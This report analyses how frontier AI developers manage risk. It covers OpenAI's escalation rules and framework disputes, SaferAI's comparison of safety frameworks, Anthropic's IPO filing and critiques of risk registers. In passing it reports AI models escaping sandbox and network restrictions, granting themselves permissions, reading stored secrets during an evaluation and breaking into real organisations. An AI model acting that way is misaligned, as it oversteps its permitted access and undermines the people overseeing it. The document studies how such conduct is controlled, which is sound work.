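Only the August finding clearly came from a published capability threshold. Judgement led to some cautious decisions, including the September pause, but it also led staff to let the June evaluation continue. Written triggers are most useful for on-call staff, who have little time and may not know about earlier warnings.

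### Disputes over wording

People can still disagree about what a written threshold requires. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment when the company used the model heavily for its own work, and that the company had not put them in place.

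OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. In July, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had raised the complaint, argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026) recounts the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*.

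OpenAI took a lack of evidence for autonomy to mean that it didn't need the safeguards. Six months later, in August, it took the opposite approach with Astra and tightened controls because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. The later approach is safer. If a rule has two conditions, the company should have a test for each and assume that a condition is met until the test shows otherwise.

Critics also asked in July whether the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack had already reached the "critical" level. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing any model at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about this and later called Astra the first model it had designated critical. Johnson thought the definition, read plainly, covered the earlier model, but he conceded the wording was open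 to dispute. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the attack had involved the most severe kind.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

In August OpenAI set a time limit for responding to its most serious alerts. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to establish that the alert was false.

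On 19 July, the rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But this assumes that the system would have given the alert its highest priority and that responders would have known which evaluation to stop. A tool called Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists under 9 November, is meant to help track and stop AI work. According to IThome, it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own shutdown.

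In its technical report, OpenAI also promises a protocol for misalignment incidents that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work or approve a restart. This would address the main failure of May and June, when some staff had seen the behaviour but the leaders who needed to know about it had not.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The safety posts on its newsroom page from 7 October to 9 November did not include a new version. On 18 November the company published an account of its current practice, which includes "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough, with evidence gathered throughout training. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared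 limits would also require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

OpenAI published its 30-minute rule in a blog post. It has to present any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework to the oversight bodies of two boards and publish the reasons within 30 days. It has made no similar promise about changes to the blog post.

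## What developers have published about their use of these tools

Frameworks and blog posts are a company's own descriptions of how it works. The output of a risk tool, such as a rating or a log of overdue repairs, is better evidence that the company uses the tool, especially if someone independent has checked it. A job advertisement for a risk manager is among the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the company wanted to hire one.

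Most of what AI developers have published describes a process. Anthropic's Risk Reports also give the ratings, and METR has reviewed some of them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the times of its alerts and decisions.

A company may also use a tool without publishing it. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice, so a fuller version exists. The company has decided in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a higher risk tier. These scores correspond to key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds, but the summary doesn't give them. OpenAI also has an incident response plan, which corresponds to an escalation procedure and sets out how staff judge an incident's severity and whom they notify. Outsiders know about the thresholds and the plan only from OpenAI's own statements,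 and can't judge how good they are.

### The SaferAI assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The team, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, turned the method of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each, from 0 to 100 per cent. One criterion is whether the company has described, in words or numbers, the most risk of each kind it would accept. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

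| Company | Governance | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
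| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 75% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 54% |

The four areas count equally, and Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI comes from governance. In the other three areas, OpenAI averages about 33 per cent and Anthropic 29 per cent. Their order also depends on a few close judgements. If every criterion had the same weight, raising OpenAI's score from 25 to 50 per cent on three of them would put it ahead.

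A company that adopted the best published provision for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues see this as a sign that companies could already promise much more. The combined score is highest for governance, perhaps because companies can adopt practices from banking, such as risk committees and auditors. It is lowest for risk analysis, where the researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet. That is plausible for linking a risk tolerance to test results, but a board can state how much risk it will accept without new methods.

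### Tolerances and indicators

No company scored above 22 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but did not set a risk tolerance for loss of control. No company combined an amount of harm with a probability. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input.

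Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for setting numerical thresholds for key risk indicators. They used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help from a model would be meaningful. One exception was OpenAI's threshold for the pace of AI self-improvement. Most companies also said little or nothing about tracking external changes, such as criminals becoming more skilled.

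Stelling and colleagues report that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. This finding is questionable, because xAI had published a rule that its models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The glossary in Stelling and colleagues' assessment gives the percentage of harmful requests refused as an example of a key control indicator (KCI), and xAI's rule sets a threshold for nearly the same measure.

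Companies were more precise about protecting models from theft. Google DeepMind, for example, tied its capability thresholds to graded security levels from the research organisation RAND. Safeguards against misaligned models were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6 per cent. For these, most companies described research they hoped to do.

SaferAI gave nine companies a score of zero for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet on their lists, and gave the other three no more than 10 per cent. OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to find and add new categories of risk, but the version SaferAI assessed did not.

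### Owners, officers and auditors

Microsoft was the only company that clearly designated risk owners, by giving authority to named senior executive posts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the only executive risk officer that any framework described in detail, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge other people's. Eight companies scored zero on this criterion.

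G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had the only formal risk committee at management level, whose members include the general counsel and the head of technology risk. At board level, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored highest for having a committee that could review or make the final decisions.

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, for saying that its framework was subject to the company's independent internal audit. Microsoft didn't explain whether the auditors assess the risks and safeguards themselves or only check that staff follow procedures. Outside audits were more common. G42 promised one every year, and Anthropic promised a review roughly every year, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures.

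No company promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. In practice, though, Anthropic did not redact METR's October review.

### Promises and practice

The assessment also has the opposite problem, because a company can score well for a promise it later breaks. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests. Companies also get credit for having a capability threshold, whether or not it is low enough to catch a dangerous model before release.

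California's SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Bad publicity or a lawsuit after a violation could cost the largest developers far more than the fine, which would hardly matter to them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

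SaferAI also has a stake in the benchmark. Three of the assessment's six authors helped write the method it is based on, and SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The team discloses its help to G42 and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

A bigger limitation is that the assessment counts only frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used every public document, which gave an advantage to companies that published a lot. Counting only frameworks makes the comparison fairer but excludes the best evidence of practice, such as a completed risk report, so even an excellent report would not raise a company's score.

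The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas. Its winter 2025 edition ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute SaferAI's ranking to Meta's more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models. Both rankings can be right, since a company can do more safety work than its rival but promise less of it. The index is more useful for judging a company's general conduct, and SaferAI's assessment for identifying what outsiders can hold it to.

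### What is public for each tool

The table combines these findings with the evidence from earlier sections. "No" means that developers don't appear to have published the tool, though they may still use it.

| Tool | Published? | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | No | NVIDIA says it matches hazards to its assets, which requires some list of assets |
| Risk register | No | NVIDIA describes a central store of potential hazards |
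| Risk owners | In part | Microsoft gives authority to senior executives; Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Residual risk ratings | Yes, in words | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Risk appetite statement | No | General commitments to develop AI responsibly |
| Risk tolerance | Amount of harm only | OpenAI and xAI give deaths and damage; Meta describes outcomes |
| KRI thresholds | A few | OpenAI's pace of self-improvement; most test-score thresholds are not public |
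| KCI thresholds | Withdrawn | xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions, which it dropped in June 2026 |
| Escalation rules | In part | OpenAI's 30-minute rule; its full incident plan is not public |
| Internal audit findings | No | Microsoft says that its internal audit covers its framework |

Among the tools that developers have described, NVIDIA's collection of hazards is the closest to a risk register. The company scores risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. It doesn't appear to connect the scores to specific scenarios, which makes them harder to act on. If the company rates each factor in numbered bands, the scores also share the weaknesses of the risk matrix.

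Cohere, a Canadian developer, has published ratings of the likelihood and severity of different harms, from low to very high, much like the ratings column of a risk register. Yet it had the lowest overall score in the assessment. Its framework also explains that it excludes some risks, including models that copy themselves, because Cohere considers the research on them too immature. Other companies often leave out a risk without giving a reason.

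SaferAI does not count NVIDIA or Cohere among the five companies leading in model capabilities. Companies outside those five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, so the leading developers may have something to learn from them. But a company with less capable models can make demanding promises more easily, because it is less likely to have to keep them soon.

### Frameworks that have changed

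Several of these scores are for documents that companies have since replaced. The assessment covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which earned some of its points for a pause commitment that version 3.0 removed. The newer policy also introduced regular Risk Reports and, later, a way for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review, so a new score could be higher or lower. Stelling and colleagues didn't count Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, because they considered the main policy more comprehensive.

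Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. One of them, xAI, promised in February 2025 to have outside testers attack its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named the councils that review its decisions. Version 3.0, published in September, refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The company also removed a figure from one of its thresholds. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 compares progress with unspecified "historical rates", so outsiders can no longer try to check whether the threshold has been met.

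These changes might reflect lessons the companies had learned, or only different wording for the same internal practice. Neither company explained them in a published log of changes. Anthropic did give its reasons for removing the pause commitment, so critics could dispute them.

### Older companies and younger laboratories

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had auditors, lawyers and board committees long before they built frontier models, but all four scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance. Google DeepMind's 12 per cent was the third-lowest score of the twelve.

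Older companies can rely on their existing risk staff and mention them only briefly. Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's existing safety practices, and Microsoft refers to its wider corporate governance. Younger laboratories have no existing system to refer to, so they have to describe what they have built. The older companies' low scores may therefore understate what they do.

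They also leave unclear whether corporate audit and risk departments are suited to overseeing AI risk. An audit department that is good at checking accounts may never have examined a test for sabotage, and a corporate risk function normally exists to protect the company. Microsoft could settle much of the doubt by publishing the scope of one audit of its AI framework, even if it kept the findings private.

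Outside the United States, Naver has published a framework with some unusually specific parts. The company plans to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, and gives the final decision on some risks to the board or its risk committee. The framework still scored only 10 per cent overall because it described almost no safeguards.

When SaferAI made its assessment, six companies had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection AI in the United States. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

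### Answers to the OECD

In April 2025, Anthropic completed the OECD's voluntary questionnaire for AI developers (Anthropic, 2025). Most of its answers refer to the company's Transparency Hub, a website that describes its policies. When the OECD asked whether it used quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats, the company referred to two sections of that site.

In its answers to the questionnaire, Anthropic said that it used incident reports to help identify risks and taught all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy. It didn't mention a risk register, risk appetite statement or key risk indicators. This is weak evidence that it lacked them, because none of the questions names these tools. Adding three questions would fix this: whether the developer keeps a risk register, who approves its risk tolerances, and how many of its indicators have an escalation threshold.

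### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic had to disclose much more to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration statement (Form S-1) publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks before it lists. This scrutiny makes a filing better evidence than a blog post, although the regulator doesn't test whether a company's safeguards work.

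The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An earlier draft had 80, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The SEC may have demanded the additions, but companies also revise their filings when their business changes or managers decide to disclose something new.

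Some of the warnings are specific. Anthropic discloses that its models have got around network and sandbox restrictions and given themselves permissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Published accounts of the filing don't mention an owner, rating or repair date for the risk, which a risk register would include. Investors can't tell from such a warning whether the risk is within a level the board has agreed to.

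The filing comes closer to describing Anthropic's risk capacity. International Business Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic warned a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large to insure. A company has to bear uninsurable losses from its own resources, and the largest losses could exceed them. The warning is useful to shareholders, but it doesn't give the public Anthropic's estimate of how likely such an incident is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors.

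The listing also revealed a change since SaferAI's assessment, which had found no dedicated risk committee on Anthropic's board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's existence is evidence that there is a process, but not that the process works. Minutes showing that the committee had rejected a proposal or demanded a better estimate would be evidence of that.

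The committee's influence will depend partly on who controls the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of directors, while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also considers the trust better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

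Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the filing shows who can pause a release, but that investors should test whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but that he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. That dispute was not about a specific release, but it showed that a board can have the formal power to make a decision and be unable to make it last.

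### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on how they would control their own AI development. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

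These would be new public commitments for most of the signatories. In SaferAI's assessment, none of the six scored above 25 per cent for internal audit, and only OpenAI did for a board risk committee. Anthropic has since disclosed its own committee. An external auditor could add the most because it could inspect registers, thresholds and incident plans that companies don't want to publish. The public would still need to know what the auditor examined and whether it found serious failures.

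## The criticism that registers protect the organisation more than they reduce risk

An auditor could find an owner, a rating and a review date in every entry of a company's risk register, even if nobody at the company had ever acted differently because of an entry. Some scholars think companies keep such registers because they protect the organisation from criticism, whether or not they prevent harm.

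### Managing the risk of blame

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Michael Power (2004) distinguishes primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation for missing the error. Power argues that organisations devote a growing share of their effort to secondary risk. Each new rule may be reasonable, but it also requires evidence of compliance, and staff who worry about blame can end up focusing more on that evidence than on the original danger.

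One of his examples is university references. These became blander as their writers grew more cautious, so employers began paying consultants to check applicants instead. In a risk register, the same caution could lead staff to list every danger they can think of, so that nobody can accuse them of missing one. The serious risks would then be harder to find.

Power's evidence is mostly illustrative. He began with an informal look through 20 years of accounting magazines, and he doesn't measure how much time staff spend on each kind of risk. Fear of blame can also reduce harm. For example, a developer that expects lawsuits after an AI-assisted epidemic has a reason to build a good filter. But it has less reason to build one if a signed form would protect the company just as well and cost less.

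### Risk appetite as a negotiation

In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) blamed the financial crisis partly on a poor understanding of risk appetite. Many organisations treat appetite like a thermostat setting, with the board choosing a level and managers correcting any departure from it. Power thinks appetite results from a continuing process that involves values as well as measurements. In a summary of his essay, Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) explains that a company's sales and audit departments will want different amounts of risk. Power wants organisations to make these differences explicit and keep negotiating them.

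Suppose a developer's head of research would accept a 0.1 per cent annual chance of serious sabotage, the head of security would accept 0.01 per cent, and the board settles on 0.05 per cent. If the board records only the final number, later boards won't know that anyone disagreed or what evidence should reopen the question. The board could record both positions and the reasons for its choice in half a page.

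Power also objects that ERM follows the "logic of the audit trail", with companies documenting controls inside their own boundaries and neglecting the connections between organisations. He suggests learning from business continuity management, in which specialists from different fields work together to plan how to keep an organisation running after a disaster.

Power doesn't test his claims in this essay, and he doesn't show that numerical limits are useless. His proposal still allows for them, and a bond trader still needs a limit to check before buying. His argument applies most strongly to a board that adopts a number without discussing it.

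### Plans that nobody could carry out

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil firms, had a 248-page plan for spills in those waters. Lee Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, compared the plan with what happened.

| | Alyeska's plan for a large spill | The actual spill |
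|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Light winds and low seas | Calm at first; winds of 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers | On site within five hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Chemicals to break up the oil | Probably on site within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons available; nearly 500,000 needed |
| Coordination | Every agency knows its role | Officials hesitated to make important decisions |

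Clarke, a sociologist, later called such plans "fantasy documents". In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay on BP's 2010 spill, he explains that the Alaskan planners had prepared for large spills using assumptions that suit small spills in sheltered water. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there, because someone had copied text from an older Arctic plan.

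The Alaskan plan was useful to several organisations even though it couldn't work. State regulators made Alyeska include a large spill in the plan, over the company's objections, and then approved it. Both could point to the document as proof that they were prepared. Twelve years without a catastrophe had also made people confident. By the rule of three, though, that record supports only a rate below one catastrophe every four years.

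Clarke's study is based on ten days in Alaska and about twenty interviews. Some people he spoke to thought that crews could have contained the oil during the first calm days. If so, the slow response mattered more than the plan. Clarke and Perrow describe similarly unrealistic plans outside the oil industry, for the Shoreham nuclear power station. Clarke also points out that airline pilots and nuclear operators rehearse emergencies in simulators, so his criticism applies mainly to plans that nobody has practised.

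### Mistaking the register for the risk

Helga Drummond's *MIS and Illusions of Control* (2011) applies a related argument to risk registers. A register lists only some of the things that could go wrong, but managers come to treat it as complete. If all 40 entries are green, they may conclude that the company is safe, when they know only that it is managing those 40 risks.

Drummond draws on psychology and sociology to explain this. People often feel in control of things they can't affect. Gresham College's *Predictable Surprises* gives the example of gamblers who shake dice gently when they need a low number and hard when they need a high one. Managers also prefer risks they can measure. Cranfield University reports that this preference led them to ignore, on average, 18 per cent of the key risks that remained when they assessed a project.

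Drummond's 2011 article is a discussion paper, not an experiment. Her most relevant case is Taurus, a failed computer project at the London Stock Exchange. In *The Politics of Risk* (1996), she argues that the balance of power between decision-makers determined which risks they accepted, and that risk analysis can make matters worse by encouraging people to continue. If she is right, a more accurate register alone would not have stopped Taurus.

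In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) ask what safety staff achieve. "Safety work" means activities such as writing risk assessments, while the "safety of work" means preventing injuries. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. An organisation can't easily show that it prevented injuries, so it offers evidence of its activities instead. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), Provan recalls a 26-page set of instructions for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

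Their data come partly from observing safety professionals. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that these professionals concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on affirming that safety mattered. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. But Rae told the same 2020 audience that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, and that the difficulty is knowing when. This claim is more moderate than Drummond's and easier to defend, because it allows for a register in which only some entries are useful.

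### A known risk in Ireland

The Health Service Executive (HSE), Ireland's public health service, had listed cybersecurity as a high risk in its corporate risk register before criminals attacked it in 2021. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, traces the attack to an infected spreadsheet that a member of staff opened on 18 March.

The attackers then spent eight weeks inside the network. On 12 May a hospital passed on warnings of malicious activity, and the next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The HSE did not begin an investigation. Early on 14 May the attackers encrypted its files, and the HSE switched off all its computer systems. According to The Stack, 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

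The register entry had not led to the measures it was supposed to prompt. The Irish Post's *Independent report finds there was no one responsible for cybersecurity in HSE* reports that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity and that managers knew the teams involved had too few resources. The HSE also had no written procedures for responding to a cyberattack and no list of which clinical systems to restore first.

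The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the HSE with other victims. The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70. The detection figure overstates the HSE's performance, because it recognised the attack only when the criminals locked its files. Restoring service would probably have taken even longer if the attackers had not released the key to unlock the files.

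The entry may have led to some improvements that limited the damage, but it had little visible effect on ownership, staffing or recovery. This differs slightly from the illusion Drummond describes, since a high rating should worry people. The HSE had recognised the danger but hadn't given anyone the job of dealing with it. A hospital and the Department of Health both stopped attacks on their own networks the day before, so acting on a warning could still make a difference.

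### Candid entries as evidence in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If criminals carried out the hospital attack described in the invented developer's register, the injured patients' lawyers could use it to show that the company knew its monitoring checked each account separately, and had put the chance of an attack at 0.8 per cent a year even with safeguards.

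A cautious company lawyer might therefore replace the description of the weakness with "opportunities exist to strengthen monitoring". That wording would be less damaging in court, but an engineer couldn't tell from it what to fix. Staff might also discuss the weakness only by telephone, or send every message about it to a lawyer, hoping to keep the messages confidential.

Power says more generally that demands for visible compliance drive honest opinions "underground", or into coded language with disclaimers. But he doubts that legal liability is the main cause. In his view, defensive habits have become part of how organisations work, and changing the law would make only a small difference. Similarly, field workers at one company told Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide. They feared colleagues and managers rather than courts. These accounts make it plausible that register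 entries are softened, but they don't show how often this happens.

Leaving a risk out of the register can be worse for the company than recording it. Emails, test results and former employees can still prove that the company knew about the risk, and it will have no record of having done anything about it. Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to ask about risks. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead after contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The company's board minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

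The legal effect of candour in a risk register depends largely on what the company does next. If the company records a weakness, then budgets for a repair and completes it successfully, the entry is good evidence that it took reasonable care, but if it does nothing for two years, the entry is evidence against it. A company that intends to fix its problems therefore has less to fear from writing them down. It can also protect itself by recording facts and decisions and leaving out dramatic speculation.

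### What would be lost without a register

Registers also preserve knowledge when people leave. If the engineer who discovered a weakness resigns, her successor can read why a safeguard exists before deciding whether to remove it to save money. This matters at AI companies, where several people responsible for safety have changed jobs within months.

A register can force managers to name an owner for a risk, although the HSE's experience shows that they can avoid doing so. It also gives an auditor a claim to check. Clarke could show that Alyeska's plan was unrealistic because the company had written down its assumptions. Alaska's regulators could have checked those assumptions before the spill, and their failure to do so is a better argument for stricter review than for having no plan.

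Rae and Provan offer another defence, that an organisation doing no visible safety work could not persuade outsiders it was doing enough and might have to stop operating. This explains why companies keep registers, but it gives the public little reason to trust the registers, because one that only looked good would serve the same purpose.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Developers' risk registers aren't public, so critics have judged safety frameworks and other documents instead. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's share prospectus covers the risks to investors but not to everyone else, a criticism close to Power's distinction between primary and secondary risk. But a prospectus is meant to warn investors, so it reveals little about how Anthropic manages the risks to other people.

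Drummond's argument fits the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations, because people relied on an incorrect written description of the network. A register entry for "isolated testing" would have contained the same error unless someone had checked the connection.

OpenAI's decisions support both sides. Its staff let the June 2026 evaluation continue despite earlier warning signs, but in August a written threshold led the company to pause valuable work on Astra, so that document was more than a performance. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts could still be one of Clarke's fantasy documents if responders don't practise it, although their quick response to the September breach was encouraging.

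Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. This is where the critics would expect developers' practice to differ from what they have written.

### Tests of a working register

A company can look for signs that its register affects what people do.

| Question | Working register | Ritual register |
|---|---|---|
| Has an entry changed a decision? | The owner can name a release, permission or contract that the company changed | Only the wording and review date have changed |
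| Has money moved? | The most serious risks have gained staff or equipment | A risk stays "high" for years on the same budget |
| Why do entries close? | Someone has tested the repair | The deadline has passed or the owner has left |
| What follows an incident? | Staff compare it with the entry and correct the rating | The rating stays as it was |

Incidents can also test many ratings at once. If 40 entries each give a 10 per cent chance of an event in the coming year, about four of the events should happen. If the risks are independent and the ratings are right, ten or more would happen only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Events that had no entry need a separate count, because they show how much the company's search for risks misses.

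The company's internal auditors can check the register's entries. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as reporting directly to the board and meant to have unrestricted access. Suppose a register has 300 entries, of which 30 describe safeguards that don't exist or don't work. An auditor who picks 30 entries at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. But if only one entry is false, and it concerns biological weapons, a random sample of 30 has a 10 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every entry about catastrophic harm and sample the rest.

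The auditor's access to information matters as much as the sample. Gomez and colleagues list four kinds of information: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and descriptions of controls; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs and model evaluations. An auditor who saw only the first two could approve a ritual register, because the documents would be consistent with one another. An annual audit could also miss three major model releases, since Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between them.

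Audits can also become a ritual. Power notes that auditors have historically preferred to give opinions on management's procedures, since it is harder to say whether controls work. For the hospital entry, the auditor could stage 100 new split attacks and count how many get through, because reading the record of a monitoring test would not be enough. If the monitoring stops 92 per cent of attacks, about eight should succeed, and the chance of 15 or more succeeding is less than 2 per cent.
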